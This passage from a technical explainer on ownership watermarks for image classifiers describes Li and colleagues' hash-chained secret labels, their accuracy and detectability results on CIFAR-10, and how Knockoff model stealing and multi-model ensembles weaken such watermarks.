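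Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using ordinary training pictures as the secret inputs. The owner must not be free to choose the labels, or anyone could claim a model by listing its existing mistakes. So a hash function sets them. If cₙ is the hash code of the n-th picture and K is the owner's key, the labels are:

l₁ = L(K, c₁), and lₙ = L(bₙ, cₙ) for later pictures

b₂ = h(K, c₁), and bₙ = h(bₙ₋₁, cₙ₋₁) after that

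L turns codes into a label, and h is another hash function that links each picture to the ones before it. An ordinary photograph of a ship might get the label "cat". The owner records the key and a combined code for all the pictures, with a time stamp, so that a judge can later recompute every label and check that the owner has not swapped any pictures. On a ten-class task, an accurate clean model would match about one label in ten, when the hash happens to pick the true class.

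In tests on three image collections, none of the four kinds of filter that Li and colleagues trained could distinguish the secret pictures from ordinary ones. Accuracy fell about as much as with older watermarks. With 100 secret pictures, the CIFAR-10 model was 92.49% accurate, compared with 92.40% to 92.47% for models with the older watermarks.

Li and colleagues did not test model stealing, and their defence probably makes the watermark less likely to survive it. Hashing gives each picture an unrelated label, so the network has to memorise the labels one by one and learns no shared pattern that could appear in its answers to other pictures. A similar older watermark, which gives random labels to a few training pictures, did badly in Yang and colleagues' comparison. On CIFAR-10, a soft-label Knockoff copy gave the secret answer to 21.76% of the watermark samples, against 10.24% for a clean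 model. On CIFAR-100, the copy did so for 5.12%.

An operator can also hide the watermark by combining the answers of several models. Lounici and colleagues tried this with ten models, seven of them clean, and the watermark disappeared in most cases. But each query then took about ten times as much computation to answer, and an operator who already has seven good clean models has little use for a stolen one.
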